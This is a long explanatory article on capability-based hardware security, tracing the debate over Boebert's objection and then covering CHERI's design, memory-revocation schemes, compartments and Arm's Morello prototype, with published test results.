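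| Bob | read data | read and write data and capabilities |

Alice can still put her capability into Low, but Bob can read only data from there. No capability can pass between the levels, so Bob never gains write access to Low. Miller and colleagues argue that this meets Boebert's own definition of an unmodified machine. They also cite a formal proof by Shapiro and Sam Weber that any capability system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

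They accept that Boebert is right about systems that cannot separate capabilities from data. In Amoeba, a distributed operating system, a capability was a secret string of bits, and anyone who could send a message could send the string. *On Access Checking in Capability-Based Systems* (Kain and Landwehr, 1987) had already made much the same distinction, and showed that a system cannot enforce military secrecy if it passes capabilities under the same rules as data.

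*Capability Myths Demolished* also covers revocation, for which it relies on forwarders. Jerry Leichter, quoted in Frantz (2015), complained that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint is less convincing as a defence of Boebert, because Dennis and Van Horn's C-lists, the CAP and Hydra had all kept capabilities apart from data before Boebert wrote. It has more force against machines that mix the two. The guarded-pointer paper gives a sample set of permissions in which anyone who may read a segment may also load the pointers in it, which would allow Boebert's attack to succeed. A tagged machine needs additional permissions to prevent the attack.

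Preventing it can also stop Bob from reading files he has clearance to read. If the Low segment contains a directory of capabilities for other low-level files, he cannot use them. EROS dealt with this through "weak" capabilities. Any capability Bob fetched through one was itself weak and read-only, so he could follow the directory to the files and read them but not write to them.

Miller and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, since Shapiro had built EROS and Miller had designed E, a capability-based programming language. Miller told a mailing list in *Notice of New Thread* (2003) that the USENIX Security conference had rejected their paper. But their answer to Boebert is short enough for a reader to check, and it holds if the trusted part of the system hands out the right capabilities and the kernel or hardware enforces the separation. It does not address covert channels, which Miller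 and Shapiro explicitly set aside, or Levy's complaint that an administrator cannot easily find out who can access an object. An access-control list records this in one place, whereas in a capability system the administrator may have to search every program's capabilities and work out what each program could obtain from the others.

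## How CHERI works

CHERI began in 2010 with money from DARPA, which funds long-term research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA's CRASH programme (Clean-slate Design of Resilient, Adaptive, Secure Hosts) asked research teams what they would change about computers if they could redesign them for security. Cambridge and SRI International proposed to reconsider the interface between hardware and software. *DSbD CHERI and Morello Capability Essential IP* (Watson, Woodruff et al., 2020) lists two later DARPA programmes among the project's funders, along with Google, Arm and several British and European bodies.

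Although CRASH invited a fresh start, the team kept pages, Unix and C. *The CHERI capability model*, which Woodruff, Watson and colleagues presented in June 2014, argues that earlier capability processors such as the M-Machine were technically strong but often required programmers to rewrite their software from scratch. CHERI instead adds capabilities to a conventional RISC instruction set. Its first processor ran unmodified FreeBSD before the team added capability support to the operating system. *About CHERI* (Moore, 2025) gives the practical reason for this caution: languages such as Rust suit new code, but rewriting the vast body of existing C and C++ may be impractical, whereas its owners can recompile it.

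### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit processor, a CHERI capability is 128 bits long, twice the length of an ordinary pointer. It also has a tag bit outside those 128 bits.

| Field | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| address | 64 bits | gives the byte the pointer currently refers to |
| bounds | part of the other 64 bits | give the lowest and highest addresses the holder may use, in compressed form |
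| permissions | part of the other 64 bits | give the permitted uses |
| object type | part of the other 64 bits | shows whether the capability is sealed, and which others it belongs with |
| tag | 1 bit, stored separately | marks the capability as valid |

CHERI has separate permissions for reading data, writing data, reading capabilities and writing capabilities. A tagged machine needs this distinction between data and capabilities to stop Boebert's attack. Software can also mark a capability as local, and the processor then blocks any attempt to store it through a capability that lacks permission to store local ones. Hydra's "environment" right served a similar purpose.

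The object type supports sealing, which locks a capability against use or change. A program that has two sealed capabilities with the same object type, one for code and one for data, can use a special jump instruction to unseal both and start the code. This gives CHERI an equivalent of the CAP's enter capability.

As on the System/38, a capability must start at an address that is a multiple of 16, but CHERI has one tag for every 16 bytes of memory instead of four. Standard memory chips have no spare bits for tags, so the prototypes keep them in a table in memory that programs cannot address. The table uses 8 megabytes for every gigabyte of memory. Looking up tags there could slow every memory access, so the hardware caches recently used tags. Watson and colleagues reproduce the findings of a 2017 paper by Alexandre Joannou and others, in which a simple table added less than 5% to memory traffic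 for the vast majority of applications. A hierarchical table, which exploits the uneven spread of capabilities in memory, reduced this to below 1% for most applications.

### Provenance and monotonicity

Two rules govern every capability. Provenance means that a valid capability can only be derived from another valid capability, using an instruction designed for the purpose. No instruction lets a program set the tag on arbitrary bits. Monotonicity, which earlier machines also had, means that the new capability cannot grant more access than the one it was derived from.

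When the processor is switched on, it gives the start-up code capabilities for all of memory, and all later capabilities are derived from these. *CheriABI* (Davis, Watson and colleagues, 2019) describes how software then narrows them. The kernel divides them into capabilities for its own code, its own data and the memory that programs will use. When it starts a program, it hands over separate capabilities for the program's code, data and stack. The program's memory allocator requests a large region from the kernel and receives a capability for it. A call to `malloc(32)` then returns a capability for just 32 bytes.

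Capabilities lose their tags when the kernel moves a page to disk, because disks do not store tags. The kernel records which parts of the page held capabilities. When it brings the page back, it derives equivalent ones from a broader capability it has kept. Ordinary programs cannot restore capabilities this way. If a program writes a pointer to a file and reads it back, it gets only data, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *POSIX API changes*.

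Monotonicity has deliberate exceptions. When a program jumps through a sealed capability, or when an error or system call passes control to the kernel, the code that runs next may have access that the previous code lacked. But its owner chooses the address where it starts, and the previous code can't change that address.

### An overflow and a forgery

Suppose a compiler translates `greet`, the function with the eight-byte array `name`, so that every pointer is a capability. The program already has a capability for its stack, where `name` is stored. If `name` is at the lowest address in use there, the compiled code can make a narrower capability for it with two instructions. In the notation for RISC-V, an open instruction set, they look like this:

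```
cincoffset ca0, csp, 0     # copy the stack capability, adding 0 to its address
csetbounds ca0, ca0, 8     # limit the copy to 8 bytes from that address
```

The new capability has the address 1000 and covers addresses 1000 to 1007. The loop's first eight writes succeed. On the ninth, this happens:

1. The program adds 8 to the address, giving 1008. This is outside the bounds, but the processor does not yet treat it as an error.
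2. The program tries to write a byte through the capability.
3. The processor confirms that the tag is set, that the capability is not sealed and that it permits writing.
4. It compares 1008 with the bounds, finds that the address is too high, and raises an exception instead of writing.
5. The operating system takes over and normally stops the program.

The return address stays intact. The attacker can still crash the program with long input, but cannot use this bug to choose what runs next.

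The M-Machine would have raised the exception at step 1. CHERI delays it because C allows a pointer to the position just past the end of an array, and many real programs move pointers further out of bounds and bring them back before using them. Woodruff and colleagues found many such cases when they adapted tcpdump, a program that inspects network traffic. Some led to out-of-bounds accesses that an attacker might have exploited on an ordinary processor.

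An attacker might instead try to make a pointer from a number:

```c
long n = 1000;
char *p = (char *)n;       // address 1000, but no tag
p[0] = 'X';                // the processor raises an exception
```

Converting a number to a pointer fills in the address field but leaves the tag clear, because the number was not derived from a valid capability. An attacker also cannot forge a capability by overwriting part of a valid one in memory, because an ordinary write clears the tag of any 16-byte slot it touches, even if it changes only the bits that hold the bounds. Sending an exact copy of a valid capability's bits over the network fails too, because the program receives them as untagged data. Code compiled this way also stores return addresses as capabilities, so a number written over one cannot be used as a jump target.

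### Compressing the bounds

CHERI's designers first used 256-bit capabilities, with 64 bits each for the start and the length. These were simple to check but took up a lot of room in the processor's caches. *CHERI Concentrate* (Woodruff, Joannou and colleagues, 2019) describes the compressed format that replaced them. It works much like scientific notation, which keeps a few significant digits and an exponent. The paper introduces the method with an 18-bit encoding of the bounds, meant for the smaller capabilities of 32-bit processors. This encoding stores the bounds of small objects exactly. For larger objects it keeps six binary digits of precision, so both bounds must be multiples of a power of two that grows with the object's size.

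The table shows how these rules apply to four objects, assuming each starts at a suitable address. The last column shows the lengths that the M-Machine's guarded pointers would have needed.

| Length in bytes | Bounds must be multiples of | Length after rounding | M-Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1,008 | 1,024 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 10,240 | 16,384 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,384 | 1,015,808 | 1,048,576 |

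The capability saves space by leaving out digits that the bounds share with the address. If the 1,000-byte object starts at address 4096 and memory is divided into 16-byte blocks numbered from zero, the object starts at block 256 and its rounded bounds end where block 319 begins. The last six binary digits of those two block numbers equal 0 and 63. Besides the address, the capability needs only these two values and the block size.

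The processor gets the rest of each limit from the address. If the program has moved the pointer to 4500, the pointer lies in block 281, which is 4 × 64 + 25. The processor keeps the 4 × 64 and replaces the 25 with 0 and 63, giving blocks 256 and 319. It multiplies these by 16 to get the limits 4096 and 5104. If an object extends across a multiple of 64 blocks, the processor uses a quick comparison to determine which limit to shift by one group of 64.

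The object itself ends at 5096, so an overflow of up to eight bytes would go unnoticed. The memory allocator has to leave those bytes empty, or the program could reach into the next object. In practice this wastes little memory. Woodruff and colleagues never saw FreeBSD's standard allocator reserve a block that needed more than six digits, because it already rounds sizes for its own purposes. The 128-bit format also has 41 bits for the bounds instead of 18, so it can describe larger objects exactly.

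If the address in a compressed capability moved too far from its object, the processor would reconstruct the wrong bounds. The full format therefore lets the address move a limited distance outside the object, and the processor invalidates the capability if the address goes further. On many C benchmarks, Woodruff and colleagues measured 50% to 75% fewer second-level cache misses with compressed capabilities than with 256-bit ones.

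### Hybrid and pure-capability code

The CHERI compiler can translate C in two ways. In hybrid code, only the pointers that a programmer marks become capabilities:

```c
char *p;                   // an ordinary 64-bit address
char * __capability q;     // a capability
```

When old code uses an ordinary integer pointer, the processor checks the address against a default capability held in a special register. If this capability covers the program's whole memory, the old code runs as before, but an error in it can still damage data that newer code protects. A programmer can narrow the default capability to confine the old code, though this adds some complexity and slows the program somewhat.

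In pure-capability code, every pointer is a capability, including those the compiler creates, such as return addresses. The default capability is empty, so the program has no other way to reach memory. The source code mostly stays the same, but some common habits no longer work. One is storing a pointer in a `long` and converting it back later, which looks much like the forgery shown earlier. Programmers have to use `uintptr_t`, C's integer type for holding pointers, because the CHERI compiler keeps the whole capability in it.

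Davis and colleagues counted the changes they made to FreeBSD's headers, libraries, programs and tests. There were 268, and these were the most common kinds:

| Cause | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| how functions receive arguments | 62 | calling a function without declaring its arguments correctly |
| numbers stored as pointers | 39 | returning −1 in place of a pointer to signal failure |
| pointers stored as numbers | 37 | keeping a pointer in a `long` |
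| alignment | 31 | rounding a pointer up to a suitable address |
| size of pointers | 26 | reserving only eight bytes for one |

A few programming practices, such as combining two pointers with exclusive-or, had no direct replacement. But Davis and colleagues expected a new compiler setting to make many of the other changes unnecessary.

### Results from the MIPS prototypes

The team's first design extended the 64-bit version of MIPS, a RISC instruction set from the 1980s. The researchers ran it at 100 MHz on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The capabilities in the 2014 paper had no separate address field, so a program stepped through an array by raising the capability's lower bound. Because of monotonicity, it could never step back. C programs that subtracted one pointer from another did not work. The team later added the address field, which lets a pointer move while its bounds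 stay fixed.

Woodruff and colleagues chose tags over separate capability segments because programs mix pointers and data, the same reason Fabry had given. Their processor used 32% more logic than the same design without capabilities, and its maximum clock speed was 102.54 MHz, down from 110.84 MHz. They had made little attempt to optimise either version.

They also ran four small benchmarks built around linked data structures, which suit CHERI badly because so much of the data is pointers. In one benchmark, an item grew from 24 bytes to 96 and no longer fitted in a 32-byte cache line. The slowdown was negligible while the data fitted in the caches and rose in steps as it outgrew them. CHERI was still substantially faster than CCured on all four. CCured is a tool that adds bounds checks in software and removes those it can prove unnecessary.

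Those benchmarks could not show whether a whole operating system would work. For the 2019 paper, Davis and colleagues compiled almost all of FreeBSD's programs (nearly 800) and libraries (more than 200) as pure-capability code, along with the PostgreSQL database. The kernel remained hybrid, but it now used a program's own capability whenever it read or wrote that program's memory. This prevented a form of Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which a program tricks the kernel into using its greater authority on an address the program has no right to access.

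FreeBSD's own tests produced 122 failures out of 3,669 on CHERI, compared with 90 out of 3,835 on ordinary MIPS. PostgreSQL passed 150 of its 167 tests on CHERI and all of them on MIPS. Eight of its 16 failures came from differences in sorting order or from tests that assumed a pointer was four or eight bytes long. Creating a new PostgreSQL database took 6.8% longer than on MIPS. This overhead was 11% before the team added a more efficient instruction for accessing global variables, so some of it came from details of the instruction set rather than from capabilities themselves.

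Davis and colleagues tested protection with 291 small C programs, each in versions that overran a buffer by different amounts. Address Sanitizer, the software tool in the third column, mainly helps programmers find errors before release. It made the program that creates a database use 3.29 times as many processor cycles.

| Size of error | Caught on ordinary MIPS | Caught by Address Sanitizer | Caught by CHERI |
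|---|---|---|---|
| smallest possible, usually one byte | 4 | 276 | 279 |
| 8 bytes | 8 | 286 | 289 |
| 4,096 bytes | 175 | 286 | 291 |

The 12 small errors that CHERI missed were all overflows from one part of an object into another. If a customer record contains a name followed by a credit limit, a capability for the record covers both. The compiler could give a pointer to the name tighter bounds, but some C programs use a pointer to one field to reach the whole record. Davis and colleagues left the bounds wide so that these programs would still run. Their system also had no protection yet against use-after-free.

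CHERI detected real errors as well as those planted in the tests. The team fixed dozens of bugs in FreeBSD, including one that made a command interpreter read outside a buffer when the user expanded an empty line. The designers made these measurements themselves, on a simple processor whose caches and pipeline did not resemble those of a modern high-performance chip.

### From MIPS to RISC-V and Arm

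Arm began working with the project in 2014. In 2017 the specification included sketches of CHERI for RISC-V and Intel's x86, and the 2019 version separated the general protection model from any one instruction set. The team then moved its research to RISC-V and adapted three open-source processors, from a small design for embedded devices to one that can execute several instructions at once and out of order.

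The MIPS design kept capabilities in separate registers, as the Chicago and Plessey machines did. The RISC-V and Arm versions extend each ordinary 64-bit register to 129 bits, enough for a capability and its tag, so it can hold either a number or a capability. The tag prevents a program from using one as the other. In 2020 the team aligned the specification with Arm's design for Morello. Watson, Woodruff and colleagues record that Cambridge and Arm also promised not to patent the ideas that any CHERI processor would need.

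### What the proofs cover

If even one instruction let a program widen a capability's bounds, CHERI's protection would fail. By 2020 the specification was 590 pages long. The team therefore wrote mathematical models of the complete instruction sets, detailed enough to boot an operating system. For RISC-V it used Sail, a language for defining precisely what each instruction does to registers and memory. Tools translate the Sail model into an emulator, which engineers can compare with real hardware, and into definitions for a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

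Kyndylan Nienhuis and colleagues published machine-checked proofs for the MIPS version in 2020. Watson and colleagues report that the team later completed proofs of monotonicity for Morello's instruction set. Monotonicity applies to everything a program can reach, not only to the result of one instruction. A program can reach the capabilities in its registers and any others it can load from memory, either through those or through capabilities it has already loaded. It cannot gain access beyond what these capabilities allow, even by running instructions an attacker has chosen, until control passes to other code through one of the permitted exceptions to monotonicity. A compartment can therefore confine hostile code that no one has inspected.

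Such a proof applies to the model of the instruction set. A chip may still contain a design error that makes it behave differently from the model, though Woodruff and colleagues separately proved in 2019 that the circuits for decoding compressed bounds and updating addresses were correct. The proof about the model also does not show that a compiler sets the right bounds or that the kernel gives a program only what it needs. A hostile program may also learn secrets by timing other programs, as Hydra's designers had recognised.

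### One access on the CAP and on CHERI

The CAP had to read four records in memory to reach word 4/3/26, unless it had stored the result of an earlier translation. When a CHERI program reads `name[3]` with the capability already in a register, the processor adds 3 to the address and checks the access against the tag, permissions and bounds in that register. The memory-management unit then translates the resulting address, 1003, into a physical address, as it would on a conventional computer. If the capability is in memory, the program must load it first, as it would an ordinary pointer.

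| | CAP | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the bounds | tables in memory | the capability itself |
| Extra references to check a capability, if none is cached | four | none |
| Translation to a physical address | the same tables | ordinary page tables |
| Objects a procedure can name at once | 4,096 | as many as memory can hold |
| Who loads capabilities into registers | the processor, automatically | the compiled program |

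The CAP used one set of tables both to protect memory and to locate it. CHERI separates these jobs, so a program can protect an eight-byte array without adding an entry to any table. However, CHERI doubles the size of every pointer.

A CHERI capability has meaning only within one process, because it contains a virtual address. CHERI shares this limit with the CAP, whose designers came to regret it, though the CAP had it for a different reason. CheriBSD, the team's version of FreeBSD, strips the tags from pointers sent in messages between processes. As with guarded pointers, withdrawing access is harder than on machines with tables, because copies of a capability may be anywhere in the program's memory.

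## Freed memory and isolated components in CHERI

To withdraw access on CHERI, software has to find and disable every copy of a capability. C programs create this problem each time they call `free`, which should end all access to a block of memory.

### Why bounds do not stop use-after-free

In the earlier example, `session` and `key` received the same 32 bytes one after the other. On CHERI, calling `free` returns the memory to the allocator but leaves the capability for `session`, and any copies of it, unchanged. When `key` receives the same bytes, the program holds two valid capabilities with identical bounds. A write through `session` passes every check and changes `key`.

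The damage depends on the second `malloc`, because until then no other object is using the memory that `session` refers to. CHERI researchers therefore distinguish use-after-free, which is any access after `free`, from use-after-reallocation, which is access after the allocator has reused the memory for a new object. Their first methods prevented only use-after-reallocation.

### Quarantine and sweeping

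A 2019 feasibility study called CHERIvoke proposed to delay reuse until no stale capabilities remain. Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, in *Cornucopia*, describe the method and their own working version of it:

1. When a program frees a block, the allocator places it in quarantine. It also sets bits in a bitmap, which has one bit for every 16 bytes of memory.
2. When the quarantine reaches a set size, typically a quarter of the heap (the memory that `malloc` hands out), a sweep begins.
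3. The sweep examines every capability in the program's memory and looks up the bit for its lower bound.
4. If the bit is set, the capability refers to freed memory, and the sweep clears its tag.
5. The allocator then clears the bits and makes the quarantined blocks available again.

With this method, the allocator initially places `key` in different memory. It cannot reuse the old 32 bytes until every copy of `session` has lost its tag, after which a write through any of those copies raises an exception.

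The method relies on tags to distinguish pointers from numbers with the same value. An ordinary processor has no such tags, so a sweep could erase a number by mistake and corrupt the program's data. The sweep looks up each capability's lower bound rather than its address because C programs sometimes move an address outside its object. It does less work than a garbage collector because the freed blocks are already listed, and it only has to test each capability against that list.

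Sweeping after every `free` would be far too slow, so the method quarantines freed blocks and sweeps for many of them at once. This uses extra memory. If a quarter of the heap is in quarantine, the heap is a third larger than the live objects require.

CHERIvoke's designers estimated its speed on x86 computers and did not run it on CHERI hardware. They also considered only the program's own memory. Filardo and colleagues built the method into CheriBSD and extended the sweep to processor registers and to pointers that the kernel keeps for the program. They ran most of the sweep on a second processor core while the program continued. The program might copy a stale capability into a page that had already been swept, so the system recorded which pages received capabilities. It then stopped the program and swept those pages again.

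Tests of Cornucopia used eight programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard benchmark suite, on a CHERI-MIPS prototype. Compared with pure-capability code that had no protection against use-after-free, the programs ran 5.8% slower on average when the sweep ran on the same core and 1.9% slower when it ran on a second core. The network simulator omnetpp slowed the most, by 26.2% and 8.9% respectively. The two-core figures exclude the second core's work. On the slow prototype, the final pass could also stop a program with a lot of memory for whole seconds, which would make Cornucopia unsuitable for most interactive software.

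### Shorter pauses on Morello

*Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024) replaced the long pause at the end of each sweep with a short one at the start. During this pause, the kernel checks the registers and its own stored pointers, and each processor core flips a one-bit marker. Every page-table entry contains a corresponding bit, which differs from the marker until the page has been swept. When the program tries to load a capability from an unswept page, the processor interrupts it and the kernel sweeps the page first. A background thread sweeps the remaining pages.

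The program can therefore never load a capability for memory that it freed before the sweep began, so it cannot spread one to pages that are already clean. Arm added the necessary bits to Morello. Filardo and colleagues compared all three methods on that chip, using new versions of the older two:

| | CHERIvoke | Cornucopia | Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the program stops | for the whole sweep | at the end, to repeat part of the sweep | at the start, to check registers |
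| PostgreSQL: how much longer than the median the 99th-percentile transaction took | 27 ms | just under 10 ms | 5.4 ms |
| gRPC: requests handled per second | not measured | 12.9% fewer | 12.8% fewer |
| gRPC: 99th-percentile response time, compared with no revocation | not measured | 3.5 times | 2 times |

gRPC is a system that programs use to send each other requests over a network. The slowest one in a thousand of its requests took nearly ten times as long under both Cornucopia and Reloaded as with no revocation. PostgreSQL had an average heap of only 23 megabytes but freed memory so quickly that Reloaded swept it almost fifteen times a second.

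Reloaded shortened the pauses but did not make programs much faster overall. Its worst slowdown on a SPEC benchmark was 29.4%, compared with 29.7% for Cornucopia. On omnetpp, Reloaded added 23.1% and Cornucopia 24.8%, well above the 8.9% that Cornucopia had added on the older prototype. The processors and the code both differed between the two experiments, so the cause of the increase is unclear. But the early average of 1.9% is a poor estimate of the overhead on a modern chip for programs that free a lot of memory.

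Some of this overhead comes from the memory system. *CHERI-D* (2026) points out that even a sweep on another core uses memory bandwidth and fills caches with data the program does not need. CheriBSD has included Reloaded since its 23.11 release. *MMU based revocation* (Kurd, 2026) reported that the processor company Codasip was porting Reloaded to Linux on CHERI-RISC-V.

### What can happen before the sweep

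A stale capability still works until a sweep removes it. If `session` contained a password and the allocator has not erased it, the program can still read the password after calling `free`. Filardo and colleagues accepted this gap for the sake of speed, because an attacker usually needs the memory to be reallocated. Wang, Rugg and colleagues want to close it in *PoisonCap* (2026), arguing that delayed revocation can hide bugs and that an attacker might exploit the access that remains.

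The security tests of Cornucopia do not settle this disagreement. Cornucopia stopped all 1,211 programs with double-free or use-after-free errors from Juliet, a public test collection, but Filardo and colleagues had set the quarantine to zero so that every `free` triggered a sweep. The result shows that the sweep finds stale capabilities, but in a normal configuration some of these programs would finish before the first sweep. When the team started CheriBSD with the same setting, it ran slowly and exposed use-after-free bugs in the command interpreter and in cron, the program that runs scheduled jobs.

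Three other weaknesses remain even after a sweep:

- **Private allocators.** PostgreSQL and the Apache web server request large blocks from `malloc` and divide them up themselves. When they free one of the pieces, the system's allocator does not know, so the piece never enters quarantine.
- **Uninitialised memory.** A program may read a new block before writing to it and find the previous owner's data. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 Microsoft analysis, which found that CHERI's spatial and temporal protection would have mitigated over 55% of the vulnerabilities the company had patched. Uninitialised memory caused another 12%.
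- **Addresses stored as numbers.** A program may file records under the address of the object they describe. If a new object later receives the same address, the program may retrieve the old object's record, because the sweep does not change integers.

Several groups proposed hardware changes in 2026. In PoisonCap, the allocator fills a freed block with special "poison" capabilities, and the processor refuses access to any memory that holds one. Each poison capability has bounds that let an outer allocator reclaim memory that an inner one has poisoned, so private allocators can use the mechanism too. Wang and colleagues report that PoisonCap is no slower than a version of Cornucopia that erases memory before reuse.

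*PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) gives each allocation a number, called a colour, and has the hardware keep a table of the colours that are still valid. Unlike the System 250's table, this one records only whether an allocation is still live, not where it is. A call to `free` changes one entry, which disables every copy of the capability at once and lets the allocator reuse the memory immediately. The system still needs sweeps, but far fewer. SPEC programs ran about 5% slower than on the same CHERI processor without PICASSO.

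CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices, closes the gap by checking the bitmap whenever a program loads a capability. The problem was still open for larger computers in September 2026, when a draft of *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) again listed delayed reuse and the gap before the sweep among Reloaded's shortcomings.

### Calling an image decoder

The other old problem is the time it takes to switch protection domains. On CHERI, the messaging program can run its third-party photo decoder in a compartment inside the same process, where the decoder can reach only the memory and functions it has been given.

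The program first needs a way to enter the decoder without gaining access to its private data. When the process starts, trusted code creates one capability for the decoder's code and another for its working memory. It seals both with the same object type, which requires a further capability that authorises the use of that type. The messaging program receives the sealed pair, which it can use only to make a call:

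1. The program derives a read-only capability for the compressed photograph and a write-only one for the space where the finished picture should go.
2. It saves its own capabilities and creates a second sealed pair, which the decoder will use to return.
3. It clears every register except those that hold the sealed pairs and the two capabilities for the decoder.
4. It executes CInvoke, the jump instruction for sealed pairs, which checks the object types, unseals the decoder's pair and starts its code in one indivisible step.
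5. The decoder reads the photograph and writes the picture. It then clears its own registers and uses the return pair to go back.
6. The messaging program restores the capabilities it saved.

In practice, a trusted routine usually handles the saving and clearing for both sides. During the call, access to memory looks like this:

| Memory | Messaging program's access | Decoder's access |
|---|---|---|
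| private messages | read, write | none |
| compressed photograph | read, write | read |
| space for the picture | read, write | write |
| decoder's working memory | none | read, write |

If a malicious photograph exploits a bug in the decoder, the attacker can spoil the picture but cannot read the messages. Without step 3, the decoder would also receive any capability left in a register, as could happen on the System 250. Marking the two capabilities in step 1 as local can also stop the decoder from keeping them for later use.

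CInvoke leaves more of the work to software than the CAP's ENTER instruction did. For calls that need only one address and no private data, CHERI has a simpler sealed capability called a sentry, which lets its holder jump to that address but not change it.

### Compartments compared with processes

Without CHERI, the messaging program could run the decoder in a separate process. The operating system would have to create the process, switch page tables for each call and either copy the photograph or share the pages that contain it. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (Guzairov, Potanin and colleagues, 2026) notes that processes share memory in whole pages, which is wasteful when the isolated code needs only a few bytes. Watson and colleagues add that programmers have to write software that spans several address spaces.

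A CHERI compartment avoids these steps because both sides use the same page tables and a capability can cover a single byte. This is a good reason to expect faster calls, although it rests on comparing the work each method involves rather than on timings. Saving and clearing registers still takes time. The advantage should be greatest for short, frequent calls and smaller for a decoder that spends a long time on each photograph.

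### What a compartment does not stop

A compartment limits the damage a faulty component can do to memory, but the component can still misuse the access it was given. An image decoder, for example, could alter the account number in a photographed invoice. It could also run forever unless the program sets a time limit.

The functions a compartment is allowed to call can also be a weakness. If the messaging program lets the decoder call a function that saves a file under any name, the decoder could use that function to overwrite the user's documents. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, and correct bounds on every pointer would not prevent it.

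Speculative execution can also leak secrets. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start running them before the prediction is confirmed. If it is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded instructions may have changed what is in the caches. A hostile compartment may be able to detect the change by timing its own memory accesses and so work out data it cannot read. The 2019 version of the CHERI specification added features to resist such attacks, and researchers have proposed others. Gülmez and colleagues nevertheless exclude speculative-execution attacks from those PICASSO should withstand, and write that prominent earlier CHERI designs for large processors excluded them too.

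### The 2026 analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux

Guzairov and colleagues tested whether existing systems confine hostile code in practice. They assumed that an attacker already controlled one library inside a program, for example because its supplier had been compromised, and wanted data that belonged to another part of the program. They found four classes of weakness:

| Weakness | Morello Linux | CheriBSD | Defence |
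|---|---|---|---|
| the dynamic linker, which loads libraries, gives callers access to its internal records | vulnerable | vulnerable | seal the records (proposed) |
| capabilities remain in heap memory after the program frees it | vulnerable | vulnerable | erase the memory before reuse (proposed) |
| capabilities remain on a shared stack | vulnerable | protected | isolate each compartment's stack |
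| a compartment keeps a capability for heap memory that it has freed | vulnerable | protected | revocation |

In a demonstration program on CheriBSD, a hostile library obtained the main program's private encryption key. One leaked capability can be enough, because it may lead to memory that contains other capabilities. Separate processes do not have this weakness, since a pointer from one process gives no access to another's memory.

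None of the attacks forged or widened a capability, so Guzairov and colleagues blame the operating systems, compilers and linkers rather than the CHERI architecture. Their conclusion is consistent with the proofs of monotonicity, which do not cover whether a program received the right capabilities. Cook's 1978 audit of the CAP had found a similar problem. CheriBSD's compartment support was also still experimental.

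One proposed defence is to erase memory before reusing it. Cornucopia's design assumed that allocators would do this, but Filardo and colleagues ran most of their benchmarks without it. When they measured it separately on their most demanding programs, erasing memory at allocation increased running time by up to 3.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that some research allocators omit this step because of concern about speed.

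### Physical faults

CHERI's specification excludes physical attacks, such as changing a chip's voltage to make it malfunction. In *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis carried out with Ericsson, Schreyer (2026) examined what such attacks could achieve. She modified an emulator of a CHERI-RISC-V processor so that it could flip chosen bits in a capability, its tag or the revocation bitmap, or skip the check on a write to memory.

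She tried four attacks: a buffer overflow, a use-after-free, a change to security-critical data and a takeover of the program's control flow. One or two faults were enough for each. The emulator produced every fault exactly where she wanted it, so these numbers are minimums and do not show how difficult the attacks would be on a real chip. On an ordinary processor, an attacker could exploit the same software bugs without any hardware fault.

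The results matter most for equipment that strangers can handle, such as cars and industrial sensors. Attackers may not always need physical access, because software can flip bits in some memory chips by reading the same locations repeatedly, a technique known as Rowhammer. Schreyer recommends using error-correcting codes for memory that holds capabilities, checking the integrity of the revocation bitmap and performing the most important hardware checks twice.

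## Arm's Morello prototype and its test results

Before 2022, researchers tested CHERI in emulators or on reconfigurable chips running at about 100 MHz, which were too slow for trials of complete desktop or server software. Morello runs at 2.5 GHz. It let outsiders try CHERI on large programs and let Arm measure the overhead capabilities would add to a modern processor.

### A chip that Arm did not plan to sell

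Morello came out of Digital Security by Design, a British research programme that ran from 2019 to 2025. The UK government (2019) announced the programme with £70 million of public money and up to £117 million expected from industry, for the total of £187 million usually quoted. *Morello* (de Grandmaison, 2023), a set of lecture slides from Arm, describes the companies' share as more than £100 million "in kind", which normally means contributions such as staff time and equipment rather than cash. The University of Cambridge puts Arm's own commitment at over £50 million.

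UKRI, the public body that managed the programme, later added £13.5 million and eventually recognised £270 million of investment by industry. CHERI had cost much less until then. *Arm releases experimental CHERI-enabled Morello board*, by Watson, Moore and colleagues, reports that DARPA had contributed more than $30 million by the time the board appeared. The British government has since paid for a study of CHERI's adoption, outlined in *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026).

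Software companies have little reason to adapt their programs to a processor that does not exist, and a processor company has little reason to build one that no software uses. Arm took part to break this "cyclic dependency", which de Grandmaison lists first among the company's aims. Arm also wanted to learn how much overhead capabilities would add, and to hear from users, before it committed itself to any version of them, because an instruction is hard to withdraw once customers' programs depend on it.

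Arm announced that Morello would be the only processor with this instruction set, and that later designs might not run its software. This left the designers free to include features they expected to drop. They built in several ways of switching between compartments so that researchers could compare them. They also let the default capability, which limits the memory that old code with integer pointers can reach, add an offset to every address that code uses. Several copies of an old program could then run unchanged in separate regions of memory. But the processor has to add three numbers instead of two to find each address, and any delay in that part of the circuit can slow the whole chip.

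One stated purpose of Morello was to persuade competing designers to add capabilities to their processors. In *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform* (2023), Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues from Arm and Cambridge expect that many software developers will adopt CHERI only if several processor families offer it.

### From the Neoverse N1 to Morello

The engineers had about two and a half years. Inskip (2022), in *Creating the Morello Technology Demonstrator*, gives these milestones:

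| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| mid-2019 | work on the specification begins |
| September 2020 | specification final |
| a few months later | processor design complete |
| May 2021 | physical layout of the chip final |
| end of August 2021 | manufacture complete |
| January 2022 | Arm begins distributing boards |

Arm had only about twelve months for the processor work, so it modified an existing core, the Neoverse N1, which large cloud companies use in their servers. Morello has four of the modified cores and a graphics processor, on a board with 16 gigabytes of memory. By 2023 Arm had delivered around 450 boards to some 50 institutions.

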